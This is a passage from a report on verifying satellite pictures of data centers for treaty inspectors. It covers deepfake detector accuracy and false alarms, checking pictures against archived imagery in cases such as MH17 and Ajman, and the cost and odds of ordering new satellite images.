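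The best evidence on satellite images comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026) presented the Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset in November. It contains 18,410 images: 8,500 real ones from six existing collections, 7,500 that eight generators produced from scratch or by redrawing an entire real image, and 2,410 with local alterations. The researchers trained five detectors on real images from three of the collections and fakes from five of the generators, then ran three tests on the detectors.

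The easiest test used new images from the same collections and generators. The second kept those collections but used fakes from the other three generators. In the hardest test, the real images also came from unfamiliar collections.

| Detector | Accuracy, familiar sources and generators | Accuracy, new generators | Accuracy, new generators and sources | Real images correctly passed in the hardest test | Fakes caught in the hardest test |
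|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 82% | 79% |
| DINOv3-sup | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 93% | 72% |
| Co-Spy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 54% | 83% |
| SimLBR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 79% | 78% |
| UnivFD | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 68% | 72% |

AIDE, which analyzes what an image shows and searches for fine traces of generation, was nearly perfect on images from familiar generators and sources. With new generators, its accuracy fell to 0.89 because it missed 21 percent of the fakes. Accuracy fell further, to 0.81, when the real images also came from new sources. The 1,000 fakes were the same in both tests, so this second drop came entirely from the real images, of which AIDE wrongly flagged 18 percent, up from 2 percent.

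One of the "new" sources, OrbitalNet, contains images from the same four satellites that supplied two of the training collections. AIDE wrongly flagged 6 of 500 test images from those two collections, but 100 of 333 from OrbitalNet. Arndt and colleagues found that the hardest OrbitalNet images included cloudy, low-contrast and nearly featureless scenes. Increasing the contrast reduced AIDE's false alarms to 81 but slightly increased those of DINOv3-sup. An inspector therefore can't assume that a detector trained on images from one satellite will work on other pictures from that satellite.

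A data center may be an easier subject than these averages imply, because the detectors did best on sharp real images full of distinct structures. But all five did worst on fakes from RSPaint, a generator designed to change chosen parts of satellite images, although here it redrew the entire picture. AIDE detected 323 of 333 fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general-purpose generator, but only 173 of 333 from RSPaint. DINOv3-sup, which has the highest overall accuracy in the hardest test, detected 101 of the RSPaint fakes. A forger adding a hall to a real industrial park would probably use a tool like RSPaint. The dataset includes no images from Nano Banana or ChatGPT, which are easier for a forger to use.

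### Why older scores look better

*Deepfake Geography: Detecting AI-Generated Satellite Images* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) reported 95.11 percent accuracy for one type of detector and 87.02 percent for another. The study used about 138,000 images from two older datasets, DM-AER and FSI. FSI contains the fake images from Zhao's Tacoma experiment. Yerzhanuly set aside 5 percent of the images for the final test, so the detectors had already been trained on thousands of images from the same sources and generators. The paper also cites an earlier detector that reached 99.5 percent accuracy on the same two datasets.

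The Oak Ridge experiments show that such scores can fall sharply on other datasets. When Arndt and colleagues trained five detectors on FSI, all scored at least 0.98 on other FSI images but only 0.45 to 0.64 on the new dataset, where guessing would give 0.50. Detectors trained on DM-AER did somewhat better, scoring 0.54 to 0.77. Yerzhanuly used different detectors, and combining the two training sets may help, but his test provides no evidence that his detectors would recognize a fake from a modern generator.

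The older datasets are also easier for detectors. Arndt and colleagues found blurred textures and repeated patterns in many of their fakes, and a detector can learn to recognize those flaws without learning much about forgery in general. Repetition is a poor clue in images of data centers because real ones have rows of near-identical generators.

### Finding the altered part

When most of a picture is real, a single score for the whole image is of limited use because it doesn't show the inspector which building to doubt. Oak Ridge researchers had already released a small dataset for this purpose in August 2026, with 30 real images and 30 altered ones. According to Geoawesome, the researchers matched the size of each inserted object to its surroundings, because an image generator can draw a convincing aircraft that is far too large for its runway. An inspector can check scale in the same way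 by measuring trucks, parking spaces and shipping containers near the disputed building.

Arndt and colleagues used the larger dataset to test programs that mark altered pixels. They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a program marks most of the altered pixels and few others. TruFor, a program made for ordinary photographs, averaged 0.62 on the altered satellite images, and training it on the new dataset raised the average to 0.80.

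The average hides large differences between types of edit. After training, TruFor scored 0.89 on areas that an AI model had filled in and the researchers had pasted into the real image, but 0.64 on objects copied from one part of a picture to another, the most difficult type. A forger could use that method to add generators by copying a real row from the other side of the site. The copied pixels come from the same camera and have the same lighting, so they leave fewer inconsistencies to find.

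The score of 0.89 may not apply to edits made with other software, because RSPaint produced all the AI-filled areas in both the training and test images. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested the programs on unfamiliar kinds of alteration. When they trained TruFor on an earlier dataset, it scored 0.95 on that dataset's test images but 0.27 on their own. The marked areas are a good place to start comparing the picture with other images, but buildings outside them could still be fake.

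### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flagged picture is fake depends on both the detector's accuracy and the share of fakes among the pictures an inspector receives. Nobody knows what that share would be, so suppose it is 10 percent, or 100 fakes in every 1,000 submissions.

In the hardest Oak Ridge test, AIDE caught 79 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 18 percent of the real images. At those rates, in a set of 100 fakes and 900 real images, it would flag 79 fakes and 162 real images, so only about 33 percent of its flags would be right. The same calculation for the other tests gives much better results.

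| Conditions | Fakes flagged, out of 100 | Genuine pictures flagged, out of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources and generators | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| New generators | 79 | 18 | 81% |
| New generators and new sources | 79 | 162 | 33% |

An inspector usually wouldn't know which row applied, because the forger chooses the generator and a screenshot may differ from all the training images, even if those include images from the same satellite. The Oak Ridge tests did not include screenshots.

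The assumed share of fakes matters just as much. In the hardest conditions, about 81 percent of AIDE's flags would be right if half of all submissions were fake, but only about 4 percent would be right if 1 percent were fake. Detectors with similar overall accuracy can also differ in how many false alarms they raise. DINOv3-sup scored 0.82 in the hardest test, compared with AIDE's 0.81, but raised far fewer false alarms. With 10 percent of submissions fake, 53 percent of its flags would be right, although it would miss 28 of every 100 fakes, compared with 21 for AIDE.

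Confidence scores need the same caution. DW reports that a detector called ImageWhisperer rated one of the fake pictures of burning oil fields as likely AI-generated with 73 percent confidence. The rating was correct, and a visible watermark supported it, but DW warned that such tools are known to flag real images too. The program's 73 percent figure also can't account for how often the pictures sent to a particular inspector are fake.

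Running several detectors would help less than expected, because they tend to fail on the same pictures. Four of the five Oak Ridge detectors raised more false alarms on OrbitalNet than on either of the other new sources, so if several detectors flag a picture as fake, the reason could just be clouds or low contrast.

An inspector should therefore use a detector score to choose which pictures to examine first, not to decide whether any of them is authentic. Rejecting every flagged picture would cost honest insiders their evidence in 162 of the 1,000 cases in the hardest conditions, and accepting every unflagged picture would let 21 fakes through. The score is useful only if there is a queue, because an inspectorate that receives a few allegations a year can compare every picture with independent images.

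## Comparing the picture with archived imagery

A forger can make one convincing picture of a data center but can't change the dozens of images of the same site that several governments and companies took before the dispute began. If those images show an untouched field throughout the months when the data center should have been under construction, the submitted picture is false.

### What construction leaves in the archive

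The Federation of American Scientists divides the construction of a large data center into stages that an analyst can follow from above. Workers clear the ground, mark out the halls and lay foundations. They put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install the substations and cooling equipment. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to start-up, although the early planning leaves no trace on the ground.

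At Ajman, the October 2024 image shows disturbed ground, and a November 2025 image, taken 395 days later, shows a roof well under way. Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most land about every five days, so they would have passed over the site about 79 times in between. Cloud would have blocked the view on some passes, though probably not many in a desert.

Some real data centers leave a shorter construction record in archived imagery because the company moves into an existing building. xAI installed Colossus in a former appliance factory, so the archive shows no new main hall, only the substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment added around the old building. A forger could exploit this by adding only the equipment to an image of a real industrial building.

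A real warehouse under construction might suit a forger even better, because it goes through the same stages of clearing, foundations, steel and roofing as a data center. Archived images would then show a large building going up at the right time, and the forger would only have to add the power and cooling equipment to the picture.

### Sources of older images

An inspector would combine coarse images, which are frequent and often free, with sharp ones, which are irregular and often expensive.

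| Source | Resolution | How often | How far back | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat (US government, free) | 30 meters | About every 8 days with two satellites | 1972, and at 30 meters since 1982 | Dating the clearing of a large site |
| Sentinel-2 (European Union, free) | 10 meters | About every 5 days | 2015 | Following the site outline, roads, foundations and roof |
| Planet Labs' small satellites (paid) | 3 to 4 meters | Nearly every day | About 2017 | Narrowing down the date of a change |
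| Google Earth history (free) | Varies, often finer than 1 meter | Irregular, with gaps of weeks to years | About 2000 in many places | Identifying equipment and finding the original of an edited picture |
| Vantor's archive (paid) | About 30 centimeters to 1 meter | Irregular | 1999 | Checking a particular date in detail |

Khazna announced a footprint of 100,000 square meters for its Ajman data center. That area fills 1,000 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image and about 111 in a Landsat image, enough in either case to show whether a building of that size exists. A backup generator in a 12-by-3-meter container covers only about a third of one Sentinel-2 pixel, so it would at most slightly change the pixel's shade.

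Landsat and Sentinel-2 photograph nearly all land on a fixed schedule, while commercial satellites with sharper cameras mainly photograph what customers order. Vantor's *Total clarity from space to ground* (2026) advertises that its ten satellites can revisit a place up to 15 times a day, but the company's archive may contain no image of a remote field for a year because nobody ordered one.

The cost of images is a serious problem for volunteers but would be a minor one for an inspectorate. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent, sharp image usually costs a few hundred to several thousand dollars in total.

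### How to build a site history

The inspector first locates the picture using features that rarely change, such as road junctions, riverbanks, railway lines and old buildings. At Ajman, the white-roofed power station northwest of the site would be a better choice than the housing development to the east, which was still under construction. If the permanent features don't match the coordinates in the allegation, the picture shows a different place.

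Before opening any comparison images, the analyst should list the features to look for, such as the hall, the access road and each row of equipment, and note what result would count against the picture. Genuine images of the same place differ in season, sunlight and viewing angle, so an analyst who looks for differences without a list will find some even if the picture is genuine.

The next step is to go through the free images in date order and record, for each feature, the dates of the last clear image without it and the first image with it. The feature appeared at some point between those dates. Human Rights Watch's *Niger military drone strike kills 17 civilians* (2026) uses this method for a strike on the village of Kokoloko. Coarse images showed burn marks on January 7, 2026 that were absent on the morning of January 6, and NASA's fire-detection data recorded active fires that afternoon.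 A sharp image from January 20 showed which parts of the village had burned in more detail than the coarse images could, but it could not have dated the fire by itself.

The acceptable gap between the claimed date and the date of an archived image depends on how quickly the feature could appear. A data center takes more than a few weeks to build, but trucks can deliver a row of generators in a few days. To check equipment, the inspector should therefore buy sharp images taken as close to the claimed date as possible, ideally one from before it and one from after.

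The inspector also needs to search for an older image that a forger may have edited. Google Earth is an obvious source because its images are free and often sharp. The inspector should go through all its past images of the site and compare cars, puddles and piles of material with those in the submitted picture. DW traced a fake picture of a burning refinery in Qatar in a similar way. The oil tanks matched the real layout in Google Earth, and someone had added plumes of smoke that were all at nearly the same stage. If the location is unknown, a reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online, may find the original.

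Google Earth screenshots from either side cannot replace this search, because for a day in July 2026 the program itself could generate false scenes. The inspector should open the archive directly, save the images and note any scene identifiers.

### The Ajman data center

The Federation of American Scientists built a site history of this kind for Ajman, using only free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2, and compared it with Khazna's announcements.

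| Date | What the image shows | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and white storage units | Nothing yet |
| October 14, 2024 | The site outline and disturbed ground | The next day: the project had "broken ground" and would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 |
| November 16, 2024 | The early stages of a paved road | |
| April 3, 2025 | Unfinished foundations | On April 21: the "steel structures" were complete, and the initial phase was due in December 2026 |
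| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark foundation layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | Metal framework, with bare foundation at the eastern end | |
| November 13, 2025 | A roof well under way | |

The images support Khazna's claim that work had begun by October 2024. The April 3 image can't disprove the claim about steel by itself, because Khazna made the announcement 18 days later. The later images are stronger evidence against it, because builders were still working on the foundations on May 28, five weeks after the announcement.

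The opening date was also too optimistic. The frame was apparently unfinished on August 22, so the site could hardly have been operational by the end of September. By then Khazna had given a later date for the initial phase, December 2026, which the Federation of American Scientists considers much more realistic.

If an insider had submitted a fabricated picture of Ajman, dated June 2025, with a finished roof and rows of chillers, the images from June 10 and August 22 would have exposed it without any examination of its pixels. The May 2024 image suggests that the archive could also help an honest insider. It shows construction yards more than five months before Khazna announced the project, when an outsider would have had little reason to connect them with a data center. A secret site could leave similar early traces that outsiders would understand only after someone reported what the site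 was for.

Ajman is an easy case, however. It lies in a country with little cloud, its location is public, and Google Earth has at least six sharp images of it taken over about 16 months. An undeclared site might have only one or two such images.

### Flight MH17

On July 17, 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later, Russia's defense ministry released six satellite images to support its suggestion that Ukrainian forces were responsible. Two of the images showed the same part of a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk. A Buk anti-aircraft missile launcher stood in the vehicle yard in the image dated July 14 but was gone in the one dated July 17, which implied that Ukrainian troops had moved it off the base on the day of the attack.

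Researchers tested these images by examining their pixels and comparing them with other satellite images. They concluded from both methods that the images were unreliable, but the comparison produced much stronger evidence.

Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense*, from May 2015, relied partly on error level analysis, which resaves a JPEG image and measures how much each part changes. A pasted-in part may change by a different amount because it has a different compression history. Bellingcat concluded that someone had very probably added the cloud on the right of the July 17 image, but thought the unusual result for the cloud on the left had an innocent explanation, such as a change in brightness and contrast.

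Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016) examined the same scene with Tungstène, a more sophisticated program available to police and intelligence agencies. They judged that someone had "almost certainly" altered or added the cloud on the left and more than likely altered the one on the right. They also found signs of alteration around two launchers in another Russian image, but could not tell whether someone had pasted the launchers in or only sharpened them.

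Several image specialists rejected this kind of evidence. According to a blog post by ballingcat-moses (2015), the German forensics expert Jens Kriese told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that Bellingcat was doing "nothing more than reading tea leaves." In *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report*, Parry quotes Neal Krawetz, who created the software Bellingcat had used, calling the 2016 findings "outright fraud." Parry also quotes Tungstène's designer, Roger Cozien, warning that irregularities can be accidental, for instance when someone saves an image badly.

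The technical objection in Parry's article is serious, although the article is partisan and using a disputed method is not evidence of the intent to deceive that an accusation of fraud requires. Both teams had only poor copies of presentation slides, to which the ministry had openly added labels. Bellingcat's copy measured 900 by 600 pixels, and someone had processed it in Photoshop and saved it at reduced quality. The teams also disagreed about which cloud was more suspicious. Dill and colleagues acknowledged that the files were of poor quality and called on Russia to give investigators the originals.

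The comparison with other satellite images avoided most of these problems. Bellingcat found that DigitalGlobe, an American company whose archive now belongs to Vantor, had photographed the base on July 17. Bellingcat then asked its readers for money to buy the image. The forum thread *Bellingcat Analysis of Satellite Imagery Used In Russian Claims Against Ukraine* (TEEJ, 2015) quotes the appeal, which sought £800 because DigitalGlobe's minimum order was 25 square kilometers and the right to publish cost extra.

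DigitalGlobe's satellite had taken the image at 11:08 a.m. local time. The ministry's image carried the time 11:32 but no time zone. The two images should have been 24 minutes apart if the ministry meant Kyiv time, or 36 minutes apart if it meant Moscow time. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* lists five differences between the ministry's images of the base and the purchased one.

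| Feature | Russian ministry's images | DigitalGlobe, July 17 | Google Earth images that match the ministry's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buk launcher and vehicles near it | Absent on "July 17" | Present | None |
| Other parked vehicles | In one arrangement | In a different arrangement | April and May |
| Patch of vegetation | Present on "July 14" | Gone | June 19 |
| Grass | Large worn areas | No such wear | May 30 |
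| Nearby field | No plow marks | Plow marks | May 30 |

The missing launcher is the most striking difference but the weakest evidence of a false date, because a working launcher could have driven away within half an hour. Bellingcat argued that this launcher was very unlikely to have done so, since separatist forces were besieging the base and later photographs showed the launcher damaged and rusty.

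The vegetation is much better evidence. It had disappeared by July 2, and was still missing on July 17 and July 21. If the ministry's date of July 14 were right, the vegetation would have had to grow back by then and vanish again within three days. The ministry's image also showed a gap through the vegetation that was not there on May 30 but was visible on June 19. The satellite must therefore have taken the picture between May 30 and July 2. Bellingcat's narrower estimate of early June is plausible, but it depends on how closely the worn grass matches the May 30 image.

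In TEEJ's thread, which began before Bellingcat published the purchased image, one participant objected that Google Earth's dates were not reliable enough for this argument and complained that Bellingcat had not said in advance what it would compare. Another participant then looked up the July 2 image in DigitalGlobe's catalog. The clouds in the catalog preview exactly matched those in Google Earth, so DigitalGlobe's own record confirmed the date. The July 17 image also had a catalog number, and its date did not depend on Google.

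An older date still does not explain why the launcher is missing from the ministry's picture. The launcher appears in every other satellite image from May 30 to July 27 that Bellingcat examined. Someone may have moved it briefly or erased it from the picture, but the comparison can't show which.

Orbital data raised a separate doubt about the picture of two launchers in a field. Marco Langbroek, the satellite tracker who helped identify the source of President Trump's picture, wrote on his blog SatTrackCam (2016) that something looked wrong when he checked the passes of a Russian satellite, Resurs-P1. He took the criticism of the pixel analysis seriously, but his own argument did not rely on that analysis. A reader's comment below the article by Dill and colleagues quotes his finding that the satellite could have seen the site only at a slant, at 45 to 57.5 degrees above the horizon. The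 launchers in the picture did not appear to have been photographed from that angle.

The ministry insisted its images were "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time", which makes an honest mistake harder to believe. According to Promote Ukraine's *The court in the case of the MH17 crash rejects Russia's version*, official investigators also concluded that Russia had manipulated the dates. Russia never supplied the originals and reportedly said it had not kept them because of heavy cloud. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down the aircraft and found that it had disclosed inaccurate and fabricated information. That finding concerned Russia's conduct in general and rested on far more than satellite images. The comparison at the base showed that the pictures were false, but not who fired the missile.

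### The *Tehran Times* picture

The *Tehran Times* picture was one of a pair that the newspaper posted, claiming they showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The AI Incident Database's *Tehran Times* page dates the picture to February 28, 2026. The post had more than 950,000 views by the time DW checked it.

The "before" picture was a genuine satellite image, but it showed an American naval base in Manama, Bahrain. DW matched it to a Google Earth image from February 10, 2025, down to the position of each vehicle. The "after" picture was an altered version of the same image. Summers (2026) notes in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* that it had buildings at the top and bottom that were missing from the "before" picture. Google's detection tool also found a SynthID watermark in the "after" picture.

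The vehicles are strong evidence because the same arrangement is very unlikely to occur twice. In a parking lot with 40 spaces and 20 cars, there are about 138 billion possible sets of occupied spaces, so two pictures from different days would almost never match by chance. Drivers' habits make some repetition likely, but not across a whole busy lot.

The test is much weaker for vehicles that rarely move. At the Ukrainian base, the launcher stood in the same place in satellite images from April to September 2014. Similarly, an excavator that appears in the same corner of two pictures might simply not have been used between them.

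Finding the original showed that the *Tehran Times* picture was fake, but it did not rule out a real attack. Iran had in fact attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there. Summers notes that the damage included the white dome in the fake pair, although the details differed. He also cites a report that two missiles struck Al Udeid, the base in Qatar that the pictures supposedly showed.

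### Niamey airport

On the night of January 28, 2026, gunmen attacked the international airport in Niamey, Niger, and the air base beside it. Images then circulated that appeared to show the main civilian terminal on fire. According to the Taipei Times, Tomi Maxted of Vantor told Agence France-Presse that the images were almost certainly AI-generated and that the company's own imagery had helped confirm they were fake.

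SpaceNews reports that Vantor could check the picture quickly because its GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport on January 29. That image showed that the picture in news reports had AI-generated smoke and was of the wrong airport.

Runways and terminals change slowly, so an image of Niamey from a year earlier would have been enough to reveal the second problem, that the picture showed the wrong airport. The January 29 image was more useful for showing what the attack had done to the real airport. Getty Images' *Niamey Airport And Military Bases After Attack* (2026) includes a Vantor overview of the runway and military bases from that date.

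As in Bahrain, a false picture accompanied a real attack. A Planet Labs image from January 29, in Channels TV's *What We Know About Niger Airport Attack* (2026), shows damaged hangar roofs. Crisis Group's *Islamic State Assault on Niger Airport Tests Military Rulers* reports at least three damaged hangars at the air base. Planet Labs competes with Vantor, so its image is a useful second source for what happened at the airport.

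An inspector could not expect a same-day image of an ordinary field. GeoEye-1 can return to any place within three days, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vantor (company)*, but somebody has to want the picture. An attack on a capital's airport gives operators an immediate reason to take one. Smoke from an attack can clear in an hour, but checking a false claim about a data center does not require an image so close in time, because a hall that appears in a picture from Monday should still be there on Friday.

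### Where the archive fails

Cloud is the most common problem. If a site is clear on one Sentinel-2 pass in three and the passes are independent, there is about a 9 percent chance that all six passes in a month will be cloudy. If the site is clear on only one pass in ten, the chance rises to 53 percent. Cloud comes in spells and seasons, so the worst gaps will be longer than this calculation suggests. During a rainy season, builders might clear a site and lay its foundations without any usable optical image showing the work.

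A shortage of sharp images can cause similar trouble even under a clear sky. The Federation of American Scientists points out that users of free archives can't choose the dates. Its Ajman series has no image between April 3 and May 28, 2025, the period in which Khazna announced that the steel was complete. Later images made up for this gap because foundations must come before a frame. They would be less helpful in a dispute over movable equipment. If someone had parked 20 generators beside the hall in late April and removed them in early May, the series would not show them.

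Dates can also be less certain than they look. The default view in Google Earth and similar maps is a mosaic of images taken at different times. A join can run through the middle of a site, with a bare field on one side and part of a building on the other. In TEEJ's thread, the participant who checked the July 2 image also noted that the time difference between Ukraine and the western United States affected the date on the screen. An inspector should check any important date against the operator's catalog.

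The age of a map image can mislead even people who don't intend to deceive anyone. EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content* describes a video that used a Google Maps view as evidence of recent killings in Sudan. Fact-checkers at the Belgian broadcaster VRT found that the image dated from March 2024, too early to show the killings. Google Earth's history also showed the same discolored ground in years before the war began. This disproved the claim, though the fact-checkers could not be sure what the image showed. They thought it might be a cattle slaughterhouse.

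Some changes are too small to see in the frequent images. A new hall would be obvious in a 10-meter image, but a row of chillers beside an old warehouse might not be. The inspector would then need sharp images, which might be a year apart. If a coarse image doesn't show a large building, that is good evidence the building wasn't there, but a generator could easily be present without being visible.

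A careful forger could combine these weaknesses. Operators' catalogs are searchable, so the forger could find the latest sharp image of a real warehouse, add generators and chillers, and date the result two weeks later. The warehouse would have a complete and genuine construction history, and Sentinel-2 images from those two weeks would show the same roof whether or not the equipment was real. Finding the original would prove that someone had edited the picture, but equipment could still have arrived after the last sharp image. The inspector would have to order a new image to find out what stands beside the warehouse now.

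## Ordering a new image of the site

An inspector can pay for a new satellite image to find out what stands beside the warehouse now. Anyone with a credit card can order one through a reseller, a company that sells images from several satellite operators. Epoch AI mostly uses a reseller called SkyWatch, both to buy archived images of data centers and to order new ones from operators such as Vantor and the European company Airbus. An inspector could use the same service for about $725 an image, but would have to be more careful than Epoch AI about who learns of the order and who handles the file.

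### Setting up the order

According to SkyWatch's *How to Make a Tasking Order*, the customer draws an area on a map, chooses a resolution and a start and end date, and names the order. The customer can also limit the satellite's viewing angle or repeat the order, for example every week. The website then shows the maximum price.

SkyWatch advises customers to draw an area close to 25 square kilometers, because it charges for at least that much. A square of that size is 5 kilometers on a side, which leaves room for the substation, access roads and nearby power lines. Vantor's newest satellites photograph a strip 10 kilometers wide when they look straight down, and SkyWatch's *Tasking Tips* explains that a wider area may take several passes on different days. If the host moved equipment between those days, the inspector could miss it or count it twice.

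A resolution of 50 centimeters is enough to identify most of the equipment around a data center, but Epoch AI finds 30 centimeters or finer helpful for counting fans. One of its example images shows a row of chillers with 24 fans each at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. That image came from an aircraft, and an inspector is unlikely to be able to fly one over a country accused of cheating. SpaceEye-T takes the sharpest satellite images on sale, with a resolution of 25 centimeters, according to a press release reproduced in ISS Tracker's *SpaceEye-T* (2026).

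Some sellers also offer 15-centimeter images, for which SkyWatch charges only $1 more per square kilometer, but these are a poor choice for checking for fabrication. UP42's *Pléiades Neo*, a reseller's page about Airbus's sharpest satellites, gives their native resolution as 30 centimeters and lists the 15-centimeter version as processed, so software has filled in the extra pixels. An inspector trying to determine whether software invented a row of fans needs the pixels the satellite recorded. Even in a 30-centimeter image, the color is coarser than it looks, because these satellites record brightness at 30 centimeters but color at 1.2 meters, and processing combines the two.

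A satellite looking almost straight down sees more of the ground beside a tall hall, where the generators usually stand, but it gets fewer chances to take the picture. For a Pléiades Neo satellite, which orbits 620 kilometers up, lowering the maximum tilt from 30 degrees to 20 shrinks the ground within reach from about 360 kilometers on either side of the satellite's path to about 230. A large tilt also reduces detail. *Intro to WorldView 2D Tasking*, a guide that Vantor still publishes under its old name, Maxar, states that the company's newest satellites achieve 30-centimeter resolution only up to 24 degrees.

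SkyWatch sets a 14-day time window unless the customer changes it. For a standard order, Vantor and Planet Labs accept an image with up to 15 percent cloud, and Airbus accepts up to 10 percent. If the operator measures cloud over the whole ordered area, it could deliver an image that meets the limit but has the disputed building under a cloud, or reject a mostly cloudy image that shows the building clearly. Fifteen percent of 25 square kilometers is 3.75 square kilometers, more than 37 times the announced footprint of the Ajman data center. Drawing a smaller area reduces this risk, but the seller can then tell more precisely which building the inspector suspects.

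### What one image costs

The prices in the table are for a new optical image and come from SkyWatch's *Pricing*, SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025), the price list of the reseller LandInfo (2026), and UP42. UP42 says its credits are worth one euro cent each.

| Seller and date | Satellite or resolution | Price per square kilometer | Smallest area billed | Price of a 25-square-kilometer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
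| SkyWatch, late 2026 | 30 to 49 centimeters | From $29 | 25 square kilometers | $725 |
| SkyFi, August 2025 | 16 to 30 centimeters | $30 | 25 square kilometers | $750 |
| LandInfo, January 2026 | Vantor, 30 centimeters | $32.50 | 25 square kilometers | $812.50 |
| LandInfo, January 2026 | Pléiades Neo, 30 centimeters | $32.50 | 100 square kilometers | $3,250 |
| UP42, November 2026 | Pléiades Neo, 30 centimeters | From €26 | 100 square kilometers | €2,600 |
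| SkyFi, August 2025 | 31 to 50 centimeters | $12 | 25 square kilometers | $300 |

The minimum area affects the bill more than the price per square kilometer does. SkyWatch's price list gives a minimum of 1 square kilometer for new 30-centimeter images, but its *AOI Size and Cost Requirements* lists a minimum of 25, so it is safer to budget $725. The 25-square-kilometer minimum also applies to Pléiades Neo. If SkyWatch's starting price holds for those satellites, the same kind of image costs less than a quarter of what LandInfo charges. Buying directly from an operator avoids the reseller but can raise the minimum, which is 50 square kilometers at Vantor.

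All these prices are near the bottom of the Federation of American Scientists' range, which runs to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Extra requirements raise them. LandInfo adds $20 per square kilometer to lower Vantor's cloud limit from 15 percent to 5 percent, and charges 80 percent more for new 30-centimeter images of some high-demand regions. Vantor's list of high-demand areas includes the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and eastern China. If LandInfo uses the same list, a standard 30-centimeter image of Ajman would cost about $1,460.

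The cheapest new image listed on SkyFi's *Buy Satellite & Geospatial Data* costs $200. In 2025, the company charged the same amount for an image covering 25 square kilometers at a resolution between 51 centimeters and 1 meter. That resolution is too coarse to identify generators reliably.

### Paying for speed

With a standard order, the operator decides when to take the image. The customer takes little financial risk but may have to wait a long time. SkyWatch, for example, charges nothing if no satellite gets an acceptable image. Planet's *Create Tasking Orders* requires a window of at least 14 days for this kind of order and guarantees no delivery date. Vantor's equivalent, FlexView, can stay open for up to a year, according to the company's *Order New Collect Priority Types*.

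A customer who needs an image quickly can reserve a particular satellite pass. Vantor's FastView guarantees an image within a chosen 24-hour period, which must start at least eight hours after the order. Planet Labs sells individual time slots and charges 1.5 times the normal price for one less than six hours away. SkyFi also sells those slots and advertises delivery in as little as 12 hours after the satellite takes the image. At best, an inspector could have the image about 18 hours after ordering it. The draft treaty would give a host country 24 hours to open a suspected site, so an inspector who ordered the image when the council called the inspection might see it before arriving.

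These guarantees cover the satellite's pass but not the weather. In August 2025, SkyFi charged $300 for a standard 50-centimeter image, $1,000 for a reserved one, and $1,500 for a priority one. If each pass has a 40 percent chance of a clear view and the inspector keeps buying reserved passes until one succeeds, getting a clear image will take an average of 2.5 attempts and cost an average of $2,500. Checking the forecast before each order should reduce both figures. Airbus' *Reliable satellite tasking service and solutions* describes an option in which the customer picks a day, receives a forecast 24 hours ahead, and can postpone or cancel for free.

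SkyFi's August list gives a "priority surcharge" of $55 per square kilometer for a 30-centimeter image. If the customer pays that on top of the normal $30, an order for 25 square kilometers costs $2,125. Another edition of SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025) calls the corresponding fee for paired images a "priority price", which suggests that the $55 may be the full price, in which case the order would cost $1,375.

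### The chance of a clear view

The cloud calculation for archived images also applies to new orders. If each attempt has a 40 percent chance of a clear view, it has a 60 percent chance of failing. The chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, so the chance of at least one clear view is about 92 percent.

As with archived images, long cloudy spells make the real odds of a clear image worse. Clouds that block the view on Monday may still be there on Tuesday, and a second pass on the same day may help little.

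The effect can be large. Suppose each pass over a site has a 70 percent chance of a clear view in the dry season and a 10 percent chance in the rainy season, and the two seasons are equally long. The average over the year is 40 percent, but all the attempts in a two-week order will probably fall in the same season.

| Attempts | Chance of a clear view if every attempt is independent | Chance if all attempts fall in one season |
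|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% |
| 5 | 92% | 70% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% |

The 70 percent figure for five attempts is an average across seasons. Success is almost certain in the dry season, but the chance is only 41 percent in the rainy season. An inspector should use the odds for the relevant season and allow more time if they are poor. SkyWatch gives the same advice for regions with frequent monsoons or rainstorms.

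A Vantor tool rates an order's chance of success as high, medium or low, based on past cloud cover and demand for the satellites. An order in a high-demand country can't score better than medium, even in a desert. Demand for satellite time peaks from June to August, according to UP42's *Tasking priority*. Paying for priority helps an order compete with those of other customers, but if cloud persists, the practical alternative is a radar image.

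### Receiving and recording the file

SkyWatch's *FAQ* lists three files that come with each order: a PNG picture for viewing, a metadata file, and a GeoTIFF, an image file with built-in map coordinates. The GeoTIFF is the one to examine because it contains the original pixel values at full resolution. SkyWatch has already adjusted the image to fit a map, correcting for the terrain and the satellite's tilt. Customers need a premium account to get a less processed version. This would be worthwhile for an inspector, since the losing side in a dispute could question each processing step.

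The inspector should save and hash the files as soon as they arrive. SkyWatch's standard customers lose access to an order after 90 days, and a dispute between governments could easily last longer. Because SkyWatch processes the images itself, the inspector should also ask the satellite operator to confirm the scene identifier and capture time.

A log should then account for every stage between the order and the analysis. Planet distinguishes between the times when an image is ordered, scheduled, taken and delivered. The inspector can record these four times, the company or person in control at each stage, and everyone who opens the file afterward. If the accused country later claims that someone altered the image, the inspector can use the log to narrow down where that could have happened.

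### Keeping the order independent and secret

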